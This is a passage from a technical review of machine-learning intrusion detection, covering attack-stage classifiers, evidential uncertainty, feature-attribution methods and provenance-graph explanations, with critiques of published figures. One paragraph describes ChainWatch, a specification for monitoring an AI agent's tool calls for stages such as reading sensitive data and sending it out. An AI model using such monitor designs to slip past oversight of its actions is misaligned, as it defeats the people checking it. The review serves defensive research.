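| (60, 10, 0, 10) | (61, 11, 1, 11) | 84 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| (20, 20, 0, 0) | (21, 21, 1, 1) | 44 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
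| (0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The third row describes an input that strongly resembles two stages, so an analyst could look for evidence that distinguishes them. The last row describes an input that resembles none of the stages, and an analyst could treat its stage as unknown.

The evidence isn't a count of past cases, although the formulas treat it like one. Gaudenzi and colleagues trained the network to tell genuine examples of each stage from corrupted copies, which they made by flipping each bit of an input with a probability of 40%. If the two kinds of example have equal weight, the ideal evidence for a stage is the ratio

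*e*ₖ = *P*(*x* | genuine example of stage *k*) / *P*(*x* | corrupted)

Evidence of 6 for a stage means the input is six times as likely among genuine examples of that stage as among corrupted inputs. A second term in the training loss penalises evidence for the wrong stages.

### Three stages in a simulated network

The attacks took place in CyberBattleSim, a Microsoft simulator in which a program learns to break into a network. The attacker must find a login credential and use it on a target machine; trying the target without the credential ends the attack. The three stages are before the attacker finds the credential, after it finds the credential, and after it reaches the target. The neural network receives a short window of recent activity, with about 30 observations of the simulated machines at each step and two bits that nearly reveal the stage, since they report whether the attacker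 has obtained the credential and whether it has reached the target.

The model has no benign class. Gaudenzi and colleagues intend it for a honeypot, a decoy machine that no legitimate user has a reason to visit, so all activity on it is hostile. On an ordinary network, another detector would have to find the attack first.

Gradient boosting and a support vector classifier had the highest accuracy of the ten baselines, at 82.6% on a three-way choice. The LSTM baseline had an accuracy of 0.5795 and a precision of 0.3358. That precision equals 0.5795², the value for a classifier that always gives the most common stage, so that stage must make up about 58% of the test data. This makes 82.6% less impressive than it sounds. The table of accuracies does not include the evidential network itself.

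On clean data, the evidential network was more uncertain about its wrong predictions than its right ones. Gaudenzi and colleagues then flipped bits in the test inputs with a probability of 20% or 40%. Flipping observation bits raised the uncertainty, but flipping the two stage-related bits often left it low. Two bits have only four possible values, so a corrupted pair often looks like a normal one. The network relied heavily on one of these bits, so an error there could change the predicted stage while the uncertainty stayed low. With heavy noise, accuracy fell below one in three because the network predicted the rarest stage too often.

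The 40% test also uses the same kind of corruption as the training, so the network had already seen similar inputs. A new attack technique would probably produce an orderly pattern that differs from the training data, and a test with random bit flips gives little indication of how the network would respond to one. The paper describes the network's confidence as calibrated but reports no expected calibration error or Brier score. It calls the work preliminary and leaves repeated training runs for later.

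### What the uncertainty measures

If *u* measured what the network has not learned, it should shrink as the training data grow. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, proved that under several common training losses it does not. These losses include a penalty of weight λ that pulls the Dirichlet distribution towards the uniform one. For the losses based on log-likelihood, the best possible parameters are

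αₖ = 1 + *p*(*k* | *x*)/λ

where *p*(*k* | *x*) is the true probability of class *k*. Adding these up gives *S* = *K* + 1/λ. With four stages, *u* is then 0.29 for every familiar input if λ is 0.1, and 0.04 if λ is 0.01, however many examples the network trained on. In experiments, the measured epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant while larger training sets raised the accuracy.

The proof doesn't cover the loss that Gaudenzi and colleagues used, but their *u* also depends on a training setting. They gave genuine examples a weight of 0.65 and corrupted ones 0.35, which multiplies the ideal evidence by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.9 (ignoring the penalty on wrong stages). For an input six times as likely to be genuine as corrupted, with no evidence for the other two stages, *u* is 0.33 with equal weights and 0.21 with theirs. They also chose their settings to minimise uncertainty on clean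 validation data, which rewards low uncertainty whether or not the predictions are right.

Shen and colleagues still consider evidential networks useful for spotting unfamiliar inputs, and argue that they work much like the energy method that Talpini and colleagues tested. As a remedy, they train several networks on random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce their disagreement. This did better than the standard methods at spotting unfamiliar images, but training the extra networks takes more computation. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, similarly conclude that the uncertainty is relative rather than absolute. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) goes further, saying that researchers in this area have generally concluded that evidential learning is unsuitable for measuring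 epistemic uncertainty properly.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) defend the method in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*. They accept that *u* does not fall to zero even with unlimited data. They argue that it measures distributional uncertainty, the spread of plausible class probabilities for one input, rather than doubt about the network's weights, which an evidential network treats as fixed. This gives *u* a clearer meaning, but its size still depends on settings the designer chooses.

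In *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026) trace the fault to the usual penalty, which restrains evidence only for the wrong classes. The network can therefore keep lowering its loss by inflating the evidence for the right class, and it then assigns large amounts of evidence even to random noise. The stage classifier's penalty also leaves evidence for the right class unrestrained, although training on corrupted inputs should keep the evidence low for inputs corrupted in the same way. Tang and colleagues penalise evidence for all classes and cap the total. They report better detection of unfamiliar images, and prove that adding 1 to the evidence minimises a bound on the error. But their loss has the form that Shen and colleagues analysed, so it presumably does not make the uncertainty shrink with more data either.

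*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies evidential learning to clicks on search results, treats the uncertainty as a useful heuristic rather than an exact measurement. The same approach would suit a SOC. An operator could use *u* to rank alerts from one network and choose a threshold on held-out data, but should not reuse the threshold on another network or interpret a *u* of 0.33 as a one-in-three chance of error.

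### E-HiDNet

E-HiDNet, which Tijjani and colleagues tested on synthetic alerts, combines a neural network with a hidden Markov model (HMM). Three convolutional layers detect local patterns in a sequence of alerts, and two LSTM layers combine these over time. A final layer turns the result into observations for the HMM, whose five hidden states stand for entry, contact with the attacker's server, privilege escalation, discovery and exfiltration. The Viterbi algorithm then finds the most probable sequence of stages. The HMM learns its parameters without labels, and the paper does not explain how the hidden states are matched to the named stages.

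According to *S-DAPT-2026* (Tijjani, Ghita and colleagues, 2026), a program generated the dataset's alerts, which are of 14 types, and a fixed table assigned alert types to stages. A scan alert, for example, always means discovery, and an alert about Tor, an anonymising network, always means exfiltration. Because the alert type is also an input feature, a lookup table could identify the current stage without a neural network, and E-HiDNet's accuracy of 98.8% to 100% shows mainly that it learned the table. The dataset also includes the inferred stage as a field, and the E-HiDNet paper does not say whether the network received it as input.

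The table also omits alerts for data exfiltration and network intrusion, which make up 15% of the 120,000 alerts in the dataset paper. The E-HiDNet paper, which uses a slightly larger version of the dataset, gives the share of attack alerts as 40% in one place and implies 63% in another. Its test set should contain about 19,000 alerts, but the paper reports more than 57,000 correct predictions for a single stage. This might be because the sequences overlap and the same alert is counted several times.

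Forecasting the next stage is a harder test, because a lookup table for the current stage is not enough. Tijjani and colleagues compared E-HiDNet with an HMM that Ghafir and colleagues published in 2019:

| Alerts seen so far | HMM alone | E-HiDNet |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43.6% | About 70% |
| 3 | 72.8% | About 88% |
| 4 | 93.3% | 98–100% |
| 5 or more | 100% | 98–100% |

E-HiDNet's advantage over the HMM is large when few alerts are available, which is also when a forecast would be most useful. However, the HMM's figures come from its developers, whose system used fewer alert types, so the two models probably did not use the same data. A better baseline would have been E-HiDNet's own neural network with a softmax output for each stage. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether E-HiDNet's HMM component improves its predictions.

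Both models were also better at forecasting two stages ahead than one. After two alerts, E-HiDNet's accuracy was above 80% for the later stage, and the HMM's was 63%. This may be because the generated attacks follow a fixed order and often end in exfiltration, which makes the later stages easier to guess.

Tijjani and colleagues do not check whether E-HiDNet's probabilities are calibrated. Six runs on the same five events produced different stage sequences, partly because the software randomly varied the starting and transition probabilities. The predictions differed most for the early events, so the stage reported after one or two alerts depends partly on chance.

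The method for handling missed alerts also distorts the probabilities. When an alert is missing, the published algorithm tries several gap lengths and keeps the highest probability for each stage. Suppose an attack in stage A has a 50% chance of moving to stage B at each step and never returns. After one step, the probabilities of A and B are both 0.5, and after two they are 0.25 and 0.75. Keeping the higher value for each stage gives 0.5 and 0.75, which add up to 1.25, so the values are no longer probabilities, though they can still rank the stages.

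### Transitions set by hand

*ChainWatch* describes each call that an AI agent makes to an outside tool with 20 numbers, and a hidden Markov model (HMM) with hand-set transition probabilities assigns the call to one of six stages. The system raises an alert if, for instance, the agent reads sensitive data and then sends it over the network. It exists only as a specification, which the paper traces through five attacks with illustrative values, so it has no measured accuracy or false-positive rate. The transition probabilities make jumps of more than two stages unlikely, but two of the five attacks include such a jump, one from stage 1 to stage 4 and the other from stage 3 to stage 6. The HMM would therefore be biased against the correct stages in both attacks.

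### Scarce labels and uncertain boundaries

Labelled recordings of real attacks would let researchers estimate how often attackers make such jumps, but few exist. *S-DAPT-2026* reviews 12 earlier datasets and rates only three as fully stage-aware, all from simulations or test networks. It rates UNSW-NB15, one of the two datasets on which PARD-SSM's stage accuracy was reported, as having no stage information. One of DARPA's collections has about 8.7 billion events from hundreds of machines but no stage labels. Phan and Bauschert could use it only for a first round of training, in which their model learned to predict the next graph, and needed a smaller labelled collection to teach StageFinder the stages.

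Researchers also disagree about how to label attack stages. The simulated attacks in CyberBattleSim have three stages, while StageFinder uses six. StageFinder labels a network scan as reconnaissance, the first stage of an attack. The table that Tijjani and colleagues use labels it as discovery, which comes after the attacker has entered the network and gained extra privileges, although one of their examples treats a scan as reconnaissance. Both labels are reasonable, since attackers scan from outside and inside a network. Two detectors could therefore give the same scan very different stage probabilities and both be well calibrated against their own labels.

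Real attackers also repeat stages. The attacker at the supercomputing centre, for example, went back to scanning and password guessing from the captured server to try to break in elsewhere. But when Tijjani and colleagues group alerts into an attack, they allow at most one alert per stage and require the stages to occur in order. A model trained only on such sequences will give a return to an earlier stage a very low probability, and may label the password guessing as a later stage of the first break-in.

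## Feature attributions for a neural network that ranks alerts

An analyst can't tell from a stage label, even a correct one, what in the data led to it. The usual way to find out is feature attribution, which gives each input feature a share of a trained model's output. Researchers in intrusion detection often use SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. All four compare the model's output for an event with its output for altered versions of that event, so the shares depend on how the event is altered.

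### Four ways to divide a score

Suppose a detector considers only a flow's upload size and destination port. It gives a score of 0 when both are ordinary, 2 when only the size is unusual, 4 when only the port is, and 10 when both are. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the 10 by adding the features in every possible order and averaging what each one adds:

| Order | Added by upload size | Added by port |
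|---|---|---|
| Size first | 2 − 0 = 2 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Port first | 10 − 4 = 6 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 4 | 6 |

For *n* features, the share of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] · [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

where *S* runs over every group of features that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only the features in *S* are present. Kitsune's 115 statistics form about 4 × 10³⁴ groups, so SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) estimates the shares from a sample. A network also can't run with inputs missing, so SHAP fills the gaps with values from reference examples.

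LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) creates variations of the event, runs the model on them and fits a simple, usually linear, model to the results. The slopes of the linear model are the attributions. Let *a* and *b* be 1 when the size and port have their actual values and 0 when they have ordinary ones. If all four combinations have equal weight, the linear model is −1 + 4*a* + 6*b*, which gives the event a score of 9 instead of 10. But LIME gives more weight to variations close to the event. If it ignored the most distant one, where both features are ordinary, the slopes would be 6 and 8. LIME doesn't need a single reference input, but its results depend on how it generates and weights the variations.

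Integrated gradients uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as a feature changes. The gradient at the event itself can mislead. If a score rises by 1 for each failed login up to 10 and then levels off, the gradient at 30 failed logins is zero, even though failed logins caused the whole score. The method therefore averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input *x̄* to the event *x*:

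IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x̄* + α(*x* − *x̄*))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

Along the line from a baseline of no failed logins, the gradient is 1 for the first third and 0 for the rest. The average gradient is 1/3, and multiplying it by 30 gives 10, the full score.

DeepLIFT runs the network on the event and on a reference input, and compares each neuron's activation in the two runs. It then works backwards from the output, dividing each neuron's change among the neurons that feed into it, until it reaches the input features. In the login example, it also assigns all 10 points to failed logins.

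The shares from SHAP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT add up to the difference between the event's score and the reference score, apart from approximation error. A different reference therefore gives different shares. If the operator takes the reference from a time of night when large uploads are normal, the first detector's reference score is 2, upload size gets a share of 0, and the port gets a share of 8.

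### Explaining a network that ranks alerts

*Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification* (Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues, 2025) tested all four methods on alerts from the SOC of Tallinn University of Technology. Suricata, a signature-based detector, generated the alerts over 60 days in early 2022. A clustering program grouped them, and people labelled each group "important" or "irrelevant". The researchers then trained an LSTM to predict the label, using 20,000 groups split evenly between the two labels. The LSTM misclassified 15 of 4,000 test cases.

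The inputs describe alerts rather than traffic. They include how often a signature fires per day and how closely the alert group resembles earlier ones. An attribution can therefore show an analyst that the LSTM ranked an alert highly because its signature rarely fires, but not that a machine sent out four gigabytes. Another input is whether the clustering program labeled the group an outlier, and an attribution to that input only points the analyst to another algorithm's output.

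Kalakoti and colleagues computed several measures on 2,000 alerts. For faithfulness correlation, they replaced random subsets of features with baseline values and compared the change in the output with the sum of those features' attributions. Monotonicity tests whether the output rises as features are added in order of importance. For robustness, they used maximum sensitivity, the largest change in the explanation among similar inputs. Complexity is the entropy of the shares, which is low when a few features receive most of the attribution. SOC analysts also named five features that they consider important, and the last column gives the proportion of these among each method's top five:

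| Method | Faithfulness correlation | Monotonicity | Maximum sensitivity (lower is better) | Complexity (lower is simpler) | Analysts' features in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.42 | 60% | 0.362 | 3.03 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 64% | 0.025 | 2.47 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 74% | 0.177 | 2.17 | 0.34 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 78% | 0.001 | 2.26 | 0.68 |

DeepLIFT did best on every measure except complexity, where integrated gradients was slightly better. If the entropies use natural logarithms, DeepLIFT's entropy of 2.26 is equivalent to attribution split evenly over about ten features, and LIME's 3.03 to an even split over about 21.

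With 2,000 alerts, DeepLIFT's lead for this network and these settings is unlikely to be due to chance. It is less clear whether DeepLIFT would lead with other networks or settings, partly because the paper doesn't give the baseline values. Zero is a common default, and because the inputs were scaled from 0 to 1, it would represent each feature's smallest value. For the number of times a signature fires per day, the smallest value marks a signature that first fired within the past 24 hours, so zero would not be a neutral baseline for that feature.

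SHAP's reference examples were probably almost all irrelevant alerts. In the paper's illustration, the shares start from an output of 0.025, described as the average prediction, but the average on a sample with equal numbers of important and irrelevant alerts should be about 0.5. For an alert with an output of 1.00, the shares therefore add up to 0.98 instead of about 0.50. The version of SHAP tested is an adaptation of DeepLIFT that averages over reference examples, so the large gap in faithfulness between the two may come from the references rather than from the methods.

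Agreement with the analysts tests whether an explanation is plausible. The five features are the same for every alert, and a faithful explanation should disagree with the analysts whenever the network relies on something else. Another measure, the share of total attribution that goes to the five features, averaged 0.78 for DeepLIFT with a standard deviation of 25. A true share lies between 0 and 1 and can't vary that much, but this formula divides by the sum of positive and negative attributions, which can cancel to nearly zero. These averages therefore mean little.

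Faithfulness also has more than one definition. No set of shares can match every change in the output when features interact. In the two-feature example, making the size ordinary lowers the score by 6, making the port ordinary lowers it by 8, and changing both lowers it by only 10. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) instead ask, among other things, whether inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction. SHAP, unlike LIME, passes this test perfectly, because its shares add up to the output minus a constant. Yet LIME had a slightly higher faithfulness correlation than SHAP on the Tallinn alerts. Dasgupta and colleagues also point out that faithfulness depends on the distribution of inputs, so an operator would have to remeasure it after the traffic changes.

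### Which feature caused a reconstruction error

In a detector such as Kitsune, the feature with the largest reconstruction error is not necessarily the cause of the alert. *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection* (Takeishi, 2019) addressed this problem with Shapley values.

Suppose a neural network takes two inputs, byte rate and packet rate, both measured as deviations from their averages. In benign traffic, the byte rate's deviation is always twice the packet rate's. The network has one neuron in its middle layer and reconstructs each event as the nearest point that fits this ratio. It reconstructs an event with a byte rate of 10 and a packet rate of 0 as 8 and 4. The squared errors are 4 for the byte rate and 16 for the packet rate, even though the packet rate is exactly average.

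Shapley values can divide the total error of 20 in more than one way, depending on how they fill in missing features:

| Method | Byte rate | Packet rate |
|---|---|---|
| Squared reconstruction errors | 4 | 16 |
| Shapley values, missing feature set to its average | 20 | 0 |
| Shapley values, missing feature predicted from the other | 10 | 10 |

In the second row, the byte rate alone produces the full error, because the packet rate was already average. In the third row, either feature alone produces no error, because the software fills in a matching value for the other. An even split seems fairest here, because a byte rate of 10 would be normal with a packet rate of 5, and the network has learned only that the two rates go together, not which one an attack would change.

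Takeishi used the prediction approach with principal component analysis, a linear relative of the autoencoder for which the predictions can be calculated exactly. The test data described cars, not network traffic. In each of 957 trials, Takeishi replaced one of a car's 11 features with that feature's highest value in the test set. The replaced feature had the largest reconstruction error in 31.6% of trials and the largest Shapley value in 48.4%. It ranked in the top three by reconstruction error in 60.5% of trials and by Shapley value in 80.1%. Shapley values were clearly better, but the feature they ranked first was wrong more than half the time. Some of these misses were unavoidable, since a car that already had the highest value didn't change.

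Predicting missing features is much harder for a nonlinear network, especially when the remaining values are abnormal. In *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*, Takeishi and Kawahara (2020) instead fill in nearby values that minimize the anomaly score. To save time, they solve this problem once with every feature free to change and once for each feature with only that feature held fixed, then average these solutions to approximate the solutions for all other groups of features.

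*Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (2019) starts from the features with the largest reconstruction errors and uses SHAP to find which inputs influenced those reconstructions. In the example, it would start with the packet rate and find that the byte rate had pushed the reconstructed packet rate up to 4.

*XION* (Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2026) looks for broken relationships between features instead of dividing the anomaly score among them. The software learns from benign traffic which features depend on one another, then predicts each feature from those related to it. The violation score is |*x* − *x̂*|/σ, where *x* is the feature's observed value, *x̂* is the prediction and σ is the typical size of the prediction error on benign traffic. For the example event, the packet rate predicts a byte rate of 0 and the byte rate predicts a packet rate of 5. Both predictions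 are wrong, so the analyst can see that the two rates no longer have their usual relationship. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani do not claim that the method identifies the cause.

### Searching for a nearby normal event

An analyst may find it more useful to know what would have to change for the alert to disappear. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *DeepAID*, search for a reference *x** that is close to the anomaly *x* but that the detector accepts as normal:

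minimise ‖*x** − *x*‖₂ + λ‖*x** − *x*‖₀, subject to *E*(*x**) < *t*

The first term is the distance between the two events, and the second counts the features that differ. *E* is the reconstruction error and *t* the alert threshold. Every feature must also stay within its valid range. The explanation is the difference *x* − *x**. An exact search would take too long, so DeepAID repeatedly adjusts the reference using gradients, keeps the most influential change and resets the other features to their original values.

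The smallest correction doesn't always identify the cause of an alert. If the threshold in the byte-rate example is 5, lowering the byte rate from 10 to just under 5 would remove the alert, but so would raising the packet rate from 0 to just over 2.5. The formula selects the second correction because it is smaller, even if a large upload caused the alert.

Han and colleagues tested DeepAID on Kitsune by replacing the features DeepAID identified and counting how often the anomaly became normal. With a tenth of the features, DeepAID's success rate exceeded those of the other methods by more than 50%. This test favours DeepAID because its search also requires the reference to become normal. LIME and DeepLIFT were at a further disadvantage because they explained a substitute classifier that Han and colleagues had trained to approximate the detector.

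One false alarm gives better evidence of DeepAID's practical value. The explanation listed covariances and correlation coefficients of about 10²⁸, where the normal reference had values of 1 to 10. A correlation coefficient can't exceed 1, so the researchers suspected a fault in the software that computes Kitsune's statistics. A single anomaly score could not have shown them which statistics were faulty. When they replaced the software's approximation with exact calculations, false positives on Mirai botnet traffic fell from 1,556 to 79, while true positives fell only from 66,597 to 66,476.

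DeepAID still depends on an operator who can interpret the differences. Han and colleagues also warn that an attacker could design traffic that is abnormal in many features, which would make the explanation long and hard to read. *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations* (2025) applies the same idea outside security. It uses ARCANA, which looks for a correction to a few features that lets an autoencoder reconstruct the input well. ARCANA assumes that a fault affects only a few features, which may not hold for an attack that floods a network.

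### Unrealistic inputs and conflicting explanations

Replacing features one at a time can create impossible traffic, such as a flow with 5,000 bytes and no packets. The network never trained on such flows, so its output for them reveals little about how it handles real ones. Faithfulness correlation has the same weakness, because it also replaces features with baseline values. Predicting the missing features from the others keeps the traffic realistic, but as Takeishi and Kawahara note, a feature the model ignores can then receive a share of the attribution because it helps to predict a feature the model uses.

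*Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) replaces a sensor's recent readings with their training median and measures how far the anomaly score falls. According to the paper, the result describes the detector and doesn't necessarily identify a physical cause.

Different methods can also give contradictory explanations of the same alert. In *SoK*, Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2023) applied seven attribution methods to DeepLog, a network that predicts the next event in a system log. For one abnormal sequence, DeepLIFT and two simpler gradient methods gave the most weight to the first event, a routine message about receiving a block of data. Other methods gave that event a negative weight. Integrated gradients and LIME favoured a message about a process ending. DeepAID replaced the final event, an error message, with a message that verification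 had succeeded.

A security expert with more than ten years' experience told Bhusal and colleagues that the routine message should not have ranked highly. The expert also wanted a confidence level for each ranking to help choose between the methods. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) likewise reported significant differences between six methods on detecting malware and finding software vulnerabilities.

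### Explanations that look plausible

Analysts can't settle such disagreements by choosing the explanation that looks most reasonable, because the model may have relied on something unreasonable. Alzubi and Stahl (2026), in *UNAD+*, nevertheless relied largely on inspecting the explanations. Their system combines 100 anomaly detectors trained on benign traffic with a random forest that corrects the detectors' output. The forest cut the false-positive rate on CICIDS2017 from 11.34% to 0.18%. LIME explains only the forest, so an analyst doesn't learn why the anomaly detectors flagged a flow as unusual.

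Alzubi and Stahl examined representative explanations and judged them meaningful and broadly stable, but did not measure either property. For password guessing and a slow denial-of-service attack, LIME repeatedly highlighted the initial window size in the replies, which controls how much data a machine will accept at once. Alzubi and Stahl interpret this and similar features as signs of abnormal behaviour rather than spurious correlations. However, the window size depends partly on a machine's operating system, so the forest may instead have learned to recognise the server under attack. Checking this would require attacks on a different server.

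They did measure how well a decision tree could imitate the forest, and the two agreed on more than 99% of predictions. The tree and forest could still disagree about rare attacks, which are too few to affect overall agreement much. The forest for CICIDS2017 had only 81 training examples of web attacks and infiltration combined.

Attacks that the forest misclassified also had readable explanations. Alzubi and Stahl consider this useful for debugging, since an engineer can see which features pushed the forest towards the wrong class. But incorrect verdicts can have sensible explanations too, so an analyst can't use an explanation's plausibility to judge whether a verdict is correct. If a model classifies a theft of files as harmless because the packet sizes are ordinary, a faithful explanation will cite those sizes and may reassure an analyst who should be investigating.

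### Why attributions supply neither confidence nor a stage

Attributions divide a model's output among its input features, but they don't show whether that output is correct. If a classifier gives a flow a 0.99 probability of attack when the correct value is 0.01, the shares still add up to 0.99 minus the reference output. A large share for one feature doesn't indicate confidence either, because a wrong output can also produce one. The Tallinn LSTM was trained on equal numbers of important and irrelevant alerts, so an operator would have to correct its outputs for the true proportion of important alerts, with or without attributions.

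Attributions don't identify an attack stage unless the model already does. An analyst who learns that an alert came from a large upload to an unusual port may suspect exfiltration, but only by drawing on their own knowledge. For the 1,069 login alerts from the captured server at the supercomputing centre, attributions might all have pointed to repeated login attempts, which fit more than one stage. With a network like StageFinder, an analyst could compute attributions for each stage's probability, but these would explain why the network chose a stage without showing that the choice was right.

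## PROVEX and trials of explanations with security analysts

Feature attributions divide an anomaly score among input features such as a flow's upload size. An analyst investigating an intrusion often wants to know about events, such as which program started another and which files it then opened. Some detectors take records of these events as input, so an explanation of their alerts can point to specific events that the analyst can look up.

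### Scoring events in a provenance graph

A provenance graph records activity on a computer. Its nodes, as in StageFinder's graphs, are processes, files and network connections, and each edge is a timestamped event, such as a process reading a file. If a web server starts a command shell and the shell contacts an outside address, the graph contains a path from the server to that address. According to *Marlin* (2024), machine-learning detectors more often learn patterns of benign behaviour from the graph and flag departures from them.

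KAIROS, a detector published in 2024, scores one event at a time. Its graph neural network keeps a list of numbers for each node that summarises the node's history. When an event occurs, the network uses the histories of the two nodes involved to predict the type of event, such as a read, a write or the start of a program. The anomaly score is the prediction error:

score = −log P(observed event type | history)

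An event scores 0.1 if the network gave its type a probability of 90%, and 6.2 if the probability was 0.2%. KAIROS then divides time into 15-minute windows, looks for nodes with several high-scoring events, and links windows that involve the same nodes. If the combined score passes a threshold, the analyst gets an alert with a graph of the suspicious nodes and the events between them. The graph doesn't show which earlier events made the network's predictions go wrong.

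### Finding a small subgraph

Many earlier events can influence a score, because each layer of a graph neural network brings in the neighbours of the previous layer's nodes. GNNExplainer looks for a small part of the graph that is enough to produce the network's output. It gives each nearby edge *j* a weight *m*ⱼ between 0 and 1, which scales how much information passes along that edge, and adjusts the weights to minimise

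−log P(output | graph weighted by *m*) + λ Σⱼ *m*ⱼ

The first term rises if the weighted graph no longer produces the same output, and the second rises with the number of edges kept. The edges with the highest final weights form the explanation. If a shell's outside connection gets a high score because a web server started the shell, the edge between the web server and the shell should keep a weight near 1. The weights of the edges for the shell's writes to a routine log should fall towards 0.

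*PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) adds three explanation methods to KAIROS. The first, GraphMask, ranks the edges that matter most across the 25 highest-scoring events in each window. PROVEX then selects up to 20 nodes with the highest total scores and explains their events one by one, using GNNExplainer and a variant called VA-TGExplainer. The variant learns a mean and a variance for each edge's weight, because a standard explainer could select different edges from slightly different starting points. The variance could warn an analyst that an explanation is unstable, but PROVEX does not yet export it to the analyst's report.

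Choosing which output an explanation should preserve is a problem for anomaly detectors. Dhanuka and Rastogi set GNNExplainer's target to the observed event type. But KAIROS's anomaly score is the negative log-probability of that type, so minimising the first term favours edges that make the event look normal. Their formula for VA-TGExplainer has the same problem. GraphMask, as used in PROVEX, avoids it because its objective is to keep the score on the reduced graph close to the original.

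### The PROVEX case study

The case study covers one attack, on 6 April 2018, against a computer called CADETS in a DARPA exercise. KAIROS flagged the period from 11:00 to 12:15. Of 118,635 events, 10,833 scored above 5.016, meaning the network gave the observed event type a probability below 0.7%. Explaining all of them at three to five seconds each would take 9 to 15 hours, so the limit of 25 events per window is necessary.

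Dhanuka and Rastogi removed edges from the graph one at a time and ran the detector again:

| Removed edge | GraphMask weight | Change in anomaly score | Alert remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web server starts a shell | 0.85 | −78% | No |
| Shell uses a file in a temporary folder | 0.79 | −52% | No |
| Shell contacts an outside address | 0.72 | −41% | No |
| Login service writes to a log | 0.12 | −3% | Yes |
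| Scheduler uses a temporary file | 0.08 | −1% | Yes |

The three highly ranked edges clearly matter more than the two others. Their effects add up to 171%, so removing one event must also lower the scores of other events. But a simpler method, such as sorting the events by anomaly score, might have found the same three edges. PROVEX does not compare its ranking with that method or with edges chosen at random.

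The paper also reports two standard measures of fidelity for GNNExplainer:

comprehensiveness = P(original graph) − P(explanation removed)

sufficiency = P(original graph) − P(only the explanation kept)

Here P is the probability the model gives to its prediction. Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the edges the explanation marks as important should change the output. Sufficiency should be low, despite its name, because those edges should reproduce the output on their own. PROVEX reports a comprehensiveness of 0.82 and a sufficiency of 0.15. If the original probability were 0.95, it would fall to 0.13 with the important edges removed and to 0.80 with only those edges kept.

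These figures are hard to interpret. Elsewhere in the paper, Dhanuka and Rastogi define sufficiency the other way round, so that a high value is good and 0.15 would be poor. They also don't specify which probability they measured. It can't be the probability of the observed event type for the high-scoring events, because that starts below 0.7% and so can't fall by 0.82. They don't report how many events the averages cover.

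PROVEX also explained false alarms. After the attack, KAIROS flagged some harmless but rare maintenance events, and PROVEX correctly identified the unusual edges behind their scores. An analyst who recognises the maintenance job can dismiss such an alert quickly, but one who doesn't may be misled.

### Near-perfect fidelity on a sparse graph

A fidelity score can also be high because the graph is small. In *Dual Spatial-Temporal Attribution*, Nekka, Seba and colleagues (2026) built X-AddGraph to explain AddGraph, a detector that scores edges in a changing graph. They tested it on messages between 1,899 members of an online student community, with artificial anomalies added, and not on intrusion data.

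Their fidelity measure is the share of the original score that the explanation reproduces on its own, so 1 is a perfect result. X-AddGraph scored 1.00 on the anomalies that AddGraph detected and 0.997 on its false positives. A simple gradient baseline had exactly the same scores, partly because X-AddGraph uses the same gradient calculation for this part of the explanation. The graph is also sparse, with an average of only 1.75 connections per node in each snapshot, so an explanation with five edges often contains the whole neighbourhood and reproduces the original score regardless of their order.

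Nekka and colleagues acknowledge this, and their sparsity measurements confirm it. For the anomalies AddGraph was most confident about, sparsity was 0, so the explanations included every nearby edge and didn't show an analyst which ones mattered.

X-AddGraph also identifies the past snapshot that most influenced a score. In a second test, changing that snapshot shifted the score by 0.127 on average, compared with 0.074 for a random snapshot. The test used only ten edges from each of four groups, over two runs, but it was easier to fail than the first test because a method that chose badly could have done worse than the random choice. PROVEX's graphs can have tens of thousands of nodes and edges per window, so its neighbourhoods may be large enough for a fidelity score to be informative, but the paper doesn't report their sizes.

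### From fidelity to usefulness

Researchers can measure fidelity without involving analysts. No analysts took part in a formal study of PROVEX, although its full title describes it as enhancing analysts' trust. Dhanuka and Rastogi compared the raw alert with the explained one themselves and received informal feedback from peers. They list a user study and a working dashboard as future work.

Because analysts' time is expensive, researchers have looked for substitutes. *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection* (Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, 2015) uses classifiers trained on labelled anomalies as simulated analysts. Each explanation reveals features one at a time, in order of importance, and the fewer features the simulated analyst needs to reach a confident, correct verdict, the better the explanation. This measures the effort needed to reach a decision, but not whether a person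 would misunderstand a feature or trust a wrong verdict.

Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBuddy*, tested their assistant on people. ContextBuddy suggests which kinds of information, such as packet counts or payload data, to examine for a particular alert, but it doesn't explain a detector's score. The researchers trained it to imitate the choices of simulated analysts, which were reinforcement-learning programs.

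Thirteen people took part, and 12 of them had never used an intrusion detector. Each classified four alerts with all the features, four with only ContextBuddy's selection, and four with the option of switching between the two:

| | All features | ContextBuddy's selection | Free to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct classifications | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
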